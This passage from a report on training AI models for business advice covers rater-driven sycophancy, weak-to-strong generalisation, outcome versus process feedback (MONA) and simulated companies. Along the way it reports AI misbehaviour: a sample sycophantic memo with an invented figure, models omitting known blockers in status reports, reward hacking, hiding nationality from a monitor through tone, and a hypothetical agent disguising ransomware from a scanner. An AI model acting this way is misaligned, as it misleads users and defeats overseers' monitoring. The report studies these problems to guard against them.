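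### Are human ratings to blame?

Two papers from late 2026 suggest that ratings cause less sycophancy than many researchers had assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, they were already about as sycophantic on average as the finished versions. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or reduced it in the other five.

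One of the largest increases in sycophancy came after preference training, in a further stage that used verifiable rewards. The model OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 81.8% of the time before that stage and 93.5% after it. Sharma and colleagues also noticed sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, but argued that a reward model that strongly discouraged it should have removed it.

Yang and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may differ. Some developers have AI models make the comparisons, so a result about preference training isn't always about human raters. Ratings may also affect a model indirectly, if the example answers come from older models trained on ratings.

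In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values from people in five countries. The researchers point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't a fault, and much of this preference for agreement occurred where users' claims were valid.

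The datasets differed most when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In those cases, people on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company may therefore be able to avoid much of the problem through its choice of raters and instructions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that adding a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. This complicates the advice that a manager should tell the model what matters to her. She should probably state her priorities without revealing which option she prefers.

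Besides being sycophantic, a model can make its work look better than it is by leaving out what went wrong. OpenAI tested its latest models for this, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions.

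This fault should worry the head of operations most, because a status report that omits a blocked task is worse than no report. But Mowshowitz relays the finding without an explanation of its cause. Human ratings could encourage such omissions, since a report of finished work looks better than a report of a missing file, but so could an AI grader or a program that checks only part of the work. The cause is also unclear for GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI reportedly cancelled in September 2026 over deceptive behaviour (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*). The case shows that deception remains a practical problem, but it isn't evidence about the effect of human ratings.

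The case against ratings is strongest for GPT-4o, because its developer named them as a likely contributor to the model's sycophancy. Ratings also seem to encourage some of the sycophancy in models trained by paid raters, though usually not most of it.

### A vibe check that can still teach

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" that measures what looks good to people, not whether the language model has solved the problem (quoted in Willison, 2024). A program can reward a win in a game, but Karpathy asked what the equivalent would be for summarising an article or telling a joke. He also said that developers can't run RLHF for long before the model learns to game the score, which fits the overoptimisation that other researchers have measured.

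He was right about what a reward model measures, but what looks good to people is often good, and training on it can bring real improvements. The best example is the corrected reading experiment, in which accuracy rose by 23 points. That reward model had learned from general human preferences, not from the right answers to questions about these stories. Once it could read the passage, favouring the answers people would like mostly meant favouring correct ones. Part of the gain presumably came from the reward model's own ability to read, but training on human preferences had taught it to apply that ability usefully.

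Other results also suggest that training on ratings improves the work itself. OpenAI's early summarising model learned to copy whole sentences because raters liked them, but its summaries were also accurate far more often. Hosking and colleagues found that overall ratings captured six of their ten types of error, and the other four were very rare. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased.

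Even a "vibe check" can be valuable if the right person does it. OpenAI's staff use that phrase for hands-on testing by experts, some of whom sensed the problem with GPT-4o when users' ratings and automatic tests did not reveal it. For business advice, training on ratings should bring real gains in whatever the rater can verify or recognise from experience, but there is a danger in relying on ratings for everything else the advice depends on.

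### A persuasive memo that gives bad advice

Suppose the head of operations tells a model that she is inclined to cut the scope of the warehouse software, and asks for a recommendation. A model that has learned to please hurried raters might write this:

> You are right to favour a smaller first version. It is clearly the best option, and the team can deliver it by 30 June. Six extra developers would cost $360,000 over five months, and cancelling would waste the $1.4 million you have already invested. 78% of companies that cut the scope of a late logistics project meet their revised date. The lead developer describes the stock-records module as "nearly finished", and the remaining milestones are realistic. The team will agree the shorter list of features by 14 March, finish development by 25 April, finish testing by 30 May and go live in every warehouse by 30 June. Your two biggest customers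 will welcome a firm date.

The memo is clear, specific and polite, and the arithmetic is correct. Somebody who knows the project would find it alarming.

| What the memo offers | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| A 78% success rate | The model invented the figure |
| A quotation from the lead developer | Her sentence continues "apart from the link to the old system, which nobody has started" |
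| The $1.4 million already invested | The money is gone whichever option the company chooses |
| Dated milestones | Testers find 40 faults a week and developers fix 30, so the backlog is growing |
| Happy customers | The head of sales has promised both of them the full version |
| A smaller first version in every warehouse | The warehouses can't run the old and new software side by side, so a smaller version is useless |

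The last fault is fatal, and no sentence in the memo is obviously false because of it. The memo simply doesn't mention how the warehouses would switch systems. A better answer might be much less impressive:

> I wouldn't commit to the smaller version yet. It only works if the warehouses can run both systems at once, and the project files suggest they can't. I'd check with the warehouse managers this week. Faults are accumulating faster than the team can fix them, so a release by 30 June is unlikely with any option. Whether to add staff or cancel depends on how much work the link to the old system needs, which nobody has estimated.

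This memo contradicts the reader, gives no timetable and states that the choice between the remaining options can't be made yet. A rater with ten minutes and no access to the project files can check the cost of the extra developers and see that the milestones are in a sensible order. That rater may well prefer the first memo, and the reward model will then learn to give similar memos higher scores.

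## Can a model become better than the people who rate it?

A rater who prefers the persuasive memo about the warehouse software passes that mistake on to the model. But a model can do better than its raters. Their individual errors can cancel out, the raters can recognise better work than they could produce, or their feedback can draw out knowledge the model already has. Researchers have evidence for all three routes, mostly from tasks with known answers.

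### Averaging away blunders

The clearest example of errors cancelling out comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in games from an online chess site. The training data included the moves and the results, but didn't mark which moves were good. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1,300. Both reached a rating of about 1,500.

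They did this only when the researchers changed how the models chose moves. The model gives each possible move a probability. If it chooses moves in proportion to those probabilities, it reproduces its teachers' mixture of good moves and blunders, and Zhang and colleagues proved that it then can't beat its best teacher on average. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the most likely move. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the move its teachers would have played most often, which works like a vote among the teachers.

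The best move wins this vote even if only 40% of players find it, as long as the others make different mistakes. But as with raters, voting can't remove a mistake that most players share.

Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model that learned from the weakest players still chose a strong chess engine's top move only 30% of the time, up from 23%. The work by Zhang and colleagues shows only that a model can remove errors, and they say it offers no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

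A third model learned from players with ratings up to 1,500 and failed to surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players were too alike. Random mistakes may explain the difference between a player rated 1,000 and one rated 1,500, but they don't explain the difference between a player rated 1,500 and one rated 2,000. In common positions, the moves in this model's training games did vary less, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

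The paper also proves that a model can beat all its teachers if each is right about a different area and guesses at random elsewhere. This is encouraging for the late project, where the lead tester, the warehouse manager and the finance director each understand a different part of the problem. But people rarely guess at random outside their own field. The finance director may lean towards cancelling, whatever the question. And a narrow domain may have only four specialists, who could all have learned the same bad habits at the same company.

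### Recognising work that you couldn't have produced

If a model writes several plans and a rater picks the best, training makes similar plans more common, so the next batch is better. Repeating this can lead the model to write better plans than the rater could have written. This may partly explain why raters came to prefer the summaries of OpenAI's later model to human-written ones.

This route depends on the intuition behind RLHF, that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Leike claims this holds for AI alignment research in particular, but he offers it as a premise and doesn't measure it.

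The premise is plausible for a status report, since most managers can recognise a clear one even if they write badly. It is much less plausible for the warehouse software decision, because spotting the fatal flaw in the persuasive memo takes the same knowledge of the warehouses as writing a good plan.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) makes a similar point about open-ended writing, where preferences from non-experts "cannot certify expert—let alone superhuman—quality". A model stops improving from human ratings when the raters can no longer tell which plan is better.

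### Drawing out what the model already knows

A language model's training text includes a great deal about late software projects, some of it written by people who know more than the model's raters do. Feedback might teach the model what kind of answer people want, and the model might then use what it learned from that text to give a better answer than the raters could have recognised. Researchers use the term weak-to-strong generalisation for cases where a capable model learns from a weaker supervisor and outperforms it.

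Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using small models in place of human raters. They trained a small model on the correct answers to half of the questions in a dataset, then had it answer the other half. They then trained a much larger model on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones. They also trained a separate copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

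They summarised the results as the performance gap recovered:

(large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

The measure is 0 if the large model does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In a small experiment with photographs, an old image-recognition model identified 56.6% of objects correctly. A newer model scored 60.7% when it learned from the old model's labels and 63.7% when it learned from correct ones. It therefore gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, which puts the measure at about 0.58.

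The main experiments covered three kinds of task, with very different results.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest models |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Almost none with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
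| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

On the language tasks, the researchers got much better results by also training the large model to keep its confident answers when the labels contradicted them. With the weakest supervisor and the largest model, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

On the chess puzzles, larger models recovered less of the gap than smaller ones with the same supervisor. Some models taught by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models with no puzzle training. Training in steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, helped.

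Going in steps didn't help with the third task, reward modelling. Some extra training on the text of the conversations, without anyone's preferences, did help. When the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, the recovery rose to between 30% and 40%, but they could find that moment only by checking against the correct labels.

### What the reward-modelling result means for fuzzy tasks

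Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to judging business advice, and it gave the worst results. For example, a weak supervisor might predict people's preferences correctly 60% of the time, while a large model could reach 75% with good labels. If training on the weak supervisor's labels recovers a tenth of that gap, the large model reaches only 61.5%. On this evidence, a company that trains a capable model on business graduates' ratings may get little more than a business graduate's judgement, even if the model knows more.

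Leike, who co-wrote the study, sees the result as some evidence that RLHF won't keep working as models overtake their raters. But he calls this an argument by analogy, because people differ from small models. He also said in 2024 that raters could usually still tell whether a chatbot's answer was good.

The experiment also couldn't have detected judgement better than the raters' own, because the "correct" labels in this task were themselves people's preferences. If most people liked answers with dated milestones, a model that ignored the dates would have lost marks. The experiment measured how well a large model could recover human judgement from a poor copy of it. Burns and colleagues don't know why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks. Perhaps raters' preferences are partly arbitrary, so a model can't work them out from general knowledge. If so, the result would be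 less discouraging for advice that depends mainly on facts.

Burns and colleagues list several ways in which their set-up differs from people supervising a more capable model:

- Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may simply copy human errors. The large models in the experiments were surprisingly bad at copying their supervisors' errors, and the largest copied them least.
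- The large models had probably seen people perform similar tasks in their training text. Abilities beyond human level may be harder to draw out, because no text demonstrates them.
- Small models may make different kinds of mistakes from people.
- Nobody knows how developers will build future models, which may learn in different ways from today's.

The first two differences could make the results look too good. The first is more worrying for managerial advice, because a language model trained on decades of business writing has had plenty of practice at predicting what a typical manager would say. The second matters less, since people have written down a lot of good management advice. But the model can't draw on what nobody has written down, such as how a particular warehouse switches systems.

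### Mistakes the model can copy

Burns and colleagues directly tested the danger of copying. They added the weak supervisor's answer to each language question, so that the large model could easily copy it. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Training the model to favour its own confident answers barely helped. With that method, average recovery was about 5%, compared with about 80% when the supervisor's answers weren't added.

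In another test, a model learned from two sets of labels with the same number of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the model became substantially more accurate than its labels. When the mistakes came from a simpler model that it could imitate perfectly, it hardly improved on them. So whether a model can predict its raters' mistakes matters at least as much as how many mistakes they make. Raters' shared liking for dated milestones is easy to predict because the dates are in the text.

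More labels don't necessarily solve this. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that, in its framework, training on biased labels doesn't converge on the right answer. Mixing the labels with the model's own starting beliefs generally doesn't help either, because those beliefs are also biased.

None of the three routes removes an error that the raters share and the model can imitate. The chess model always falls into a trap if most of the players it learned from do. A rater who can't see the flaw in a plan will keep choosing plans that contain it. Even a model that can detect the flaw may learn not to mention it, because answers that omit it get high marks.

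With only a few specialists, the weight the model gives each one also matters a lot. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) presents a method for learning these weights when new cases differ from those the supervisors trained on. The large model first learns only from cases where all its supervisors agree, then sets the weights. It usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one that was. A company with four specialists could try something similar, but the model would start by learning any mistake that all four share. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confident wrong labels are especially harmful when cases are unfamiliar, and can make training fail altogether.

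### Training on easy cases

A company might get round its specialists' limits by asking them to rate only cases they find easy and hoping the model can then handle hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, using school science, university science, general knowledge and arithmetic problems. Easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples gave. On university science questions, even training on questions for eight-year-olds gave 57% of that improvement, while questions for 13-year-olds gave 74%.

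Some of these models had seen only ten examples, so they can't have learned much science from them. Hase and colleagues think the examples drew out what the models already knew. They also found that easy examples could be the better choice if experts mislabel hard ones twice as often. In one test, easy examples gave better results once a tenth of the easy labels and a fifth of the hard labels were wrong.

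In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to judging answers. They trained evaluators on easier competition mathematics problems, then used them to assess solutions to problems of every level. When an evaluator chose among 1,024 attempts, a model got 52.5% of the problems right. Without an evaluator, taking the most common of 256 answers gave at most 46.4%, even when the model had also trained on hard problems. The extra attempts may account for some of the difference, but the evaluators remained useful on problems harder than any they had trained on.

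Other studies found much less improvement. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, sorted questions into ten difficulty levels by how well thousands of language models had answered them. Training on one level helped less as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than with no training. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that gains from reinforcement learning on easier problems also failed to carry over to harder ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, the models got no better at hard ones.

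The two studies disagree partly about what "easy" means. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school year, but Kordi and colleagues found that these hardly match how hard questions are for models. Questions that people find easy may therefore include many that are hard for a model. A company would have to choose by the human measure, because its specialists can reliably rate only what they find easy. That makes Hase and colleagues' more optimistic study more relevant, but the company should still include any hard cases its specialists can judge with confidence.

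All these experiments used questions with known answers, and Hase and colleagues say their results may not apply to questions that nobody can reliably answer. Hard management decisions may also differ in kind from easy ones, whereas a harder mathematics problem often needs more steps of the same sort. For example, a model that has learned to spot a double-booked developer hasn't necessarily learned anything about when to disappoint a customer.

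### Does training on mathematics improve advice?

A company with few raters could also train its model on mathematics or code, where a program can check the answers, and hope that the model's advice improves too. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this with a small language model that had not been post-trained. They gave it 5,000 prompts of different kinds and scored its answers in different ways. Another AI model then compared its replies to open-ended requests with a reference model's on two standard tests.

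| Training | Wins on AlpacaEval 2 | Wins on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many subjects, checked against known answers | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Open-ended requests, scored by a reward model | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics clearly improved the model's replies. Some of that improvement may have come from the model learning to answer questions at all, since it had previously learned only to predict text. The benefit also seems to have a limit, because another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Imitating written solutions to mathematics problems, without reinforcement learning, made almost no difference to either score.

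Training on mathematics first also didn't add much to training on open-ended requests. A model trained on mathematics and then on open-ended requests scored 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. A model trained only on open-ended requests scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 and about the same on Arena-Hard.

Transfer from open-ended requests to mathematics was more impressive. The model trained only on open-ended requests improved from 71.6% to 79.2% on a mathematics test, almost matching the 79.8% achieved by training on mathematics. Its reward model had been trained on human preferences and was not given the correct answers. This supports the idea that human feedback can draw out abilities the raters weren't testing.

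Yin and colleagues got the same ranking from a second AI judge, with smaller gaps. But the judges only compared replies, and nobody followed the advice to see whether it worked. The tests weren't about management, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the best models of 2026 probably have.

Even among checkable subjects, training on one does not always help with another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped models solve puzzles but often made them worse at coding. Training on code generally helped a model that had already been trained to follow instructions, but it made a model without instruction training worse at most other tasks. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) is closer to judgement because it trained models to pick the best of several answers. Learning to choose between mathematics solutions also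 helped a model choose between programs, but learning to choose between programs helped little with mathematics. The paper attributes this partly to the tests for programs, which sometimes pass faulty code and fail correct code.

Training on mathematics might help a model find contradictions in a memo, or work out that a June release is unlikely if 40 new faults are found each week and 30 are repaired. It wouldn't teach the model that the head of operations' warehouses can't run two systems at once, or how much she minds breaking a promise to a customer.

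## Could real or simulated results replace the rater?

The most direct way for a model to learn how the head of operations' warehouses work is to make decisions and see what happens. The company could let the model choose whether to cut a project's scope, then reward it if the project succeeds. Under this approach, called outcome feedback, a persuasive memo would earn nothing if the project failed. But such results are few and slow to arrive, and a good result can come from a bad method.

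### How many decisions it takes

Suppose half of all late projects eventually succeed, and a better way of deciding would raise that to 55%. To check that it really is better, a company could use each way on some projects, chosen at random, and compare the success rates. Statisticians usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and only a 5% chance of finding a difference when there isn't one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of decisions needed on each side is roughly

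n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Larger improvements are much easier to detect, but detecting even those takes longer than a career.

| Success rate rises from 50% to | Decisions needed on each side | Time for one manager who makes four a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 1,600 | 800 years |
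| 60% | about 380 | 190 years |
| 70% | about 90 | 45 years |

Companies can act on less certainty than that, and training methods can work with less, but a few results are weak evidence. With ten decisions on each side, or five years of one manager's work, the way that raises success to 55% will come out ahead only about 59% of the time, counting a tie as half. A single rater who is right 60% of the time is about as reliable. Matching the majority vote of 25 such raters, if they make mistakes independently, would take about 210 decisions on each side. Results have the advantage when raters share a bias, such as a preference for plans with dated milestones, because those milestones don't make a project succeed.

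Outcome feedback is therefore much better suited to decisions that a company makes constantly. A company that sends 2,000 delivery reminders a week and soon learns which ones customers answer can compare two wordings in less than two weeks. A software supplier could also pool data on late projects from thousands of customers, if they agreed to have the response to each delay chosen at random.

Even then, it would be hard to tell which decisions led to the result. The head of operations might make 200 decisions during the warehouse project, which then succeeds or fails as a whole. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) notes that models working as agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task, often get only a single success-or-failure signal at the end. The simplest form of reinforcement learning gives every action the same credit. If the project fails, training makes all 200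 decisions less likely, including the good ones. Good decisions become more likely only because, over many projects, they appear more often in the successes.

Developers reduce this problem by having the model attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts. For example, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used eight attempts at each task. A company can attempt its warehouse project only once, so it has no other attempts to compare.

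### Good results from harmful methods

Collecting more results doesn't remove the safety objection. A model rewarded for quarterly profit could raise it by skipping maintenance, misleading customers or falsifying records. Training reinforces whatever methods raise the reward, and people can penalise only the ones they notice.

Penalties can also backfire. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to make money using a computer and discovers that it can send out ransomware. A scanner that checks outgoing code catches it, and the developers train the agent to avoid setting off the scanner. That training might teach a capable agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it, making the attacks harder to detect.

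The warehouse project could also go wrong in a less dramatic way. The model's emails might persuade both customers to accept the smaller version by not mentioning the features they will lose. Six weeks later, the company would have two signed agreements and would score the decision as a success.

### Rewarding each step on its merits

The usual alternative is process feedback, which judges a decision by how sound it looks at the time. Rating every step isn't enough on its own, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards over the whole task.

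Farquhar and his colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA, the method that Filan discussed on AXRP, so that a later reward can't make up for a badly rated step. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which means that training is short-sighted but the overseer looks ahead. With rᵢ as the immediate reward for step i and T as the last step, the two methods credit the step as follows:

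Ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: rᵢ + the overseer's approval of step i

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Suppose an overseer gives 3 points for moving the testers to other work and 7 for keeping them. If the testers move, nobody finds the software's faults and it ships on time. If they stay, it ships late. The company later gives 10 points for shipping on time and 5 for shipping late. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so moving the testers earns 13 points and keeping them earns 12. MONA uses only the overseer's score, so the model learns to keep the testers, even if the overseer never realises that moving them would have hidden faults.

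Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three artificial tasks where they knew what good behaviour looked like. In one, a small language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the small model to write correct but trivial tests, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers had told the small model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected the learning in subtle ways.

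In another task, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based only on the rewrite. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but warned that an English teacher with the same finances had little income left. The MONA model didn't do this, and scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality. A model that summarises a project before recommending what to do could slant its summary in the same way, and a manager would find this very hard to spot.

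The third task was a simple grid game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when a box goes in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In the published results, which *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reanalysed, an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. An agent trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

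In the experiment most like business, which the researchers describe only in an appendix, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried hints such as "I'm not going to push very hard this round", but they settled into normal bidding with either training method. So ordinary training doesn't always teach agents to cheat when cheating is profitable, although the researchers suspect that their set-up caused this result.

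### What MONA costs and what it leaves unsolved

The overseer in the grid game had perfect foresight, which no manager has. Farquhar and colleagues found that the agent could still do well with a much less accurate overseer if it was trained to look several steps ahead, though looking too far ahead brought the cheating back. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best version never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence of how MONA would work with a realistic overseer and proper training.

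MONA also stops working if the approval depends on results. In the loan task, the researchers based the approval on how well an unchanged copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The model soon went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone.

This conflicts with Christiano's idea that a scorer could wait for early results before judging a decision. If the head of operations waited to see whether the customers accepted the smaller version, she would also be rewarding whatever had made them accept it, including any misleading emails. Whether she waits should depend on how much she trusts herself to notice such things. Either way, she can safely study how past projects turned out and use what she learns to judge the model's next proposal, as long as the model she is training didn't run those projects.

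The other drawback is that a model trained with MONA will generally score lower on the measured result than one trained directly to maximise it, and some of that difference may reflect real quality. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder until it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it, so a model trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

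MONA can still produce a model better than its overseer. The researchers proved that if the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, a perfectly trained model will do at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it compares all the available steps, while a model that imitates the expert only repeats the expert's choices. In January 2025, however, the researchers advised developers to improve monitoring first and not to use MONA yet, because the agents of the time could do only limited harm.

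MONA's most serious limitation for managerial advice is that it prevents only cheating that takes several steps, so it can't prevent sycophancy, which takes a single answer. The persuasive memo about the warehouse software is also a single answer, and an overseer who liked it would approve it under MONA too. Process feedback therefore depends on the rater's judgement as much as ordinary ratings do.

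### Training in a simulated business

A simulation can avoid the delay and show what would have happened with the other options. Developers could simulate the warehouse project a thousand times overnight, cancelling it in a third of the runs, without upsetting real customers. Simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench are best known as tests of finished models, but developers can also use them for training.

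*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online retailer of computer parts. A model works as its customer support agent, with 23 software tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies. The researchers deliberately included some problems that real companies have, such as incomplete records and searches that stop at a fixed number of results without warning that there are more.

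Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks in a simulated company. The model attempted each task 16 times, each time in a fresh copy of the company. Its success rate on 150 new tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, a gain of about 17 tasks. It also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three tests of customer service and software tool use from outside the simulation. These results are encouraging, but the researchers work for Surge AI, which makes such simulations, and the outside tests didn't involve real customers either.

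The simulated retailer didn't replace the rater either, because a language model graded each final response against a rubric that experts had written for the task. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a language model simulates the whole environment and also decides the reward, so developers don't have to build a new simulation for every kind of work. But on airline and retail tests, reinforcement learning in the simulated environment added only slightly to what the model had already learned from examples.

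Role-played staff would create a similar problem. Suppose a language model plays the head of sales and gives in whenever someone makes a polite, well-organised case. The model in training will learn that such a case settles any argument about scope, but the real head of sales may be harder to persuade. The model would have learned to exploit a flaw in the simulation, much as models learn to exploit flaws in a reward model.

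### What happens in unfamiliar settings

Xi and colleagues directly tested whether skills learned in one simulation carry over to others. They trained each small language model in one of five environments, then tested it in all five. Scores rose by an average of 15 to 79 points in the training environment, while the average change in the other environments ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Transfer was uneven, as some results for the larger model, which had 7 billion parameters, show.

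| Trained in | Score in an online shop | Score on search questions | Score on household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.6 | 31.2 | 26.6 |
| Online shop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 24.1 |
| Search questions | 47.1 | 46.1 | 16.8 |
| Grid world | 10.3 | 29.4 | 28.1 |

Training on search questions made the model much better at shopping but worse at household tasks. Training in the grid world cut its shopping score by almost two-thirds. Training a model on simulated warehouse projects could likewise make it worse at something else.

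Within one environment, the training carried over well. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. So practice on simple warehouse projects might help with difficult ones, if the simulation resembles the company's real projects. Training in several environments also worked well overall, and models that learned them one after another forgot little. That may partly explain why Mehta and colleagues saw more consistent gains, since their retailer offered a wide range of tasks. But they also used a far larger model and tested it on work fairly similar to its training.

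### The gap between simulation and reality

None of these studies put the trained model to work in a real company. Robotics researchers have more experience moving from simulation to the real world, and they call the resulting difference in performance the sim-to-real gap. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes how the company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation. Figure gathered years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without any adjustments. Walking is easier to teach this way because, as the head of a robotics company put it, "the floor doesn't do anything." Hammering a nail is much harder, because small errors in the simulated forces between hand and hammer can produce a technique that fails with a real hammer.

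Lee argues that programming and mathematics are like walking, since exact rules determine whether a program or proof works. Most other office work involves people, who are almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue more broadly that a model has to keep learning from its own experience because the world is so much more complex than any simulator, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They have founded a company to build agents that do this, so they have an interest in the claim.

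Other well-informed people expect faster progress. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on a panel discussion hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, 张 writes that the three AI researchers on the panel thought AI capable of general office work could arrive within one or two years. But when Patel asked why an explosion of superintelligence might not have happened by 2036, panelist Beren Millidge said the most likely reason was a lasting gap between simulation and reality. Another panelist, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, expected that deciding what people want would be the last job left to humans. If he is right, somebody would still have to choose between cash, promises and overtime, even with a perfect simulation of the company.

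The evidence for a large gap in management is mostly an analogy with robots, and none of these sources measured it. Language models' training data also includes a lot of writing about how people behave at work, which may make simulated colleagues more realistic than simulated hammers. The gap probably varies a lot even within the warehouse project. A simple simulation can show that the backlog of faults will keep growing. One that included the company's stock records might have shown that the warehouses couldn't run two systems side by side. But it couldn't reliably predict whether the lead developer would resign if the head of operations cut the features she had spent a year building.

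Developers could narrow the gap by training a model further while it works. In the discussion that 张 summarises, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten described how Cursor, which makes programming software, tests new versions of its model every five hours and releases only those that improve. He warned that a model can start to lose its general abilities after hundreds of small updates on one company's work. Reinforcement learning causes less of this loss, but it also teaches the model less that is new. Cursor's method also relies on an internal benchmark to show whether a new version is better, and the head of operations has no such test for advice on late projects.

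## Do expert-written rubrics make judgement checkable?

In 2025 and 2026, developers tried to build an equivalent of Cursor's benchmark for tasks without checkable outcomes, mainly by having experts or models write a rubric for each prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to education, where rubrics make teachers' judgements explicit and repeatable.

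The hope is that small questions are easier to answer than big ones. A grader that can't reliably tell whether advice is good may still be able to tell whether it explains how the warehouses will switch systems.

### From criteria to a score

Suppose a specialist in warehouse software writes this rubric for the head of operations' question about her late project.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
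| Discusses whether the warehouses can run the old and new software side by side | 5 |
| Compares how fast testers find faults with how fast developers fix them | 3 |
| Points out that nobody has estimated the work on the link to the old system | 2 |
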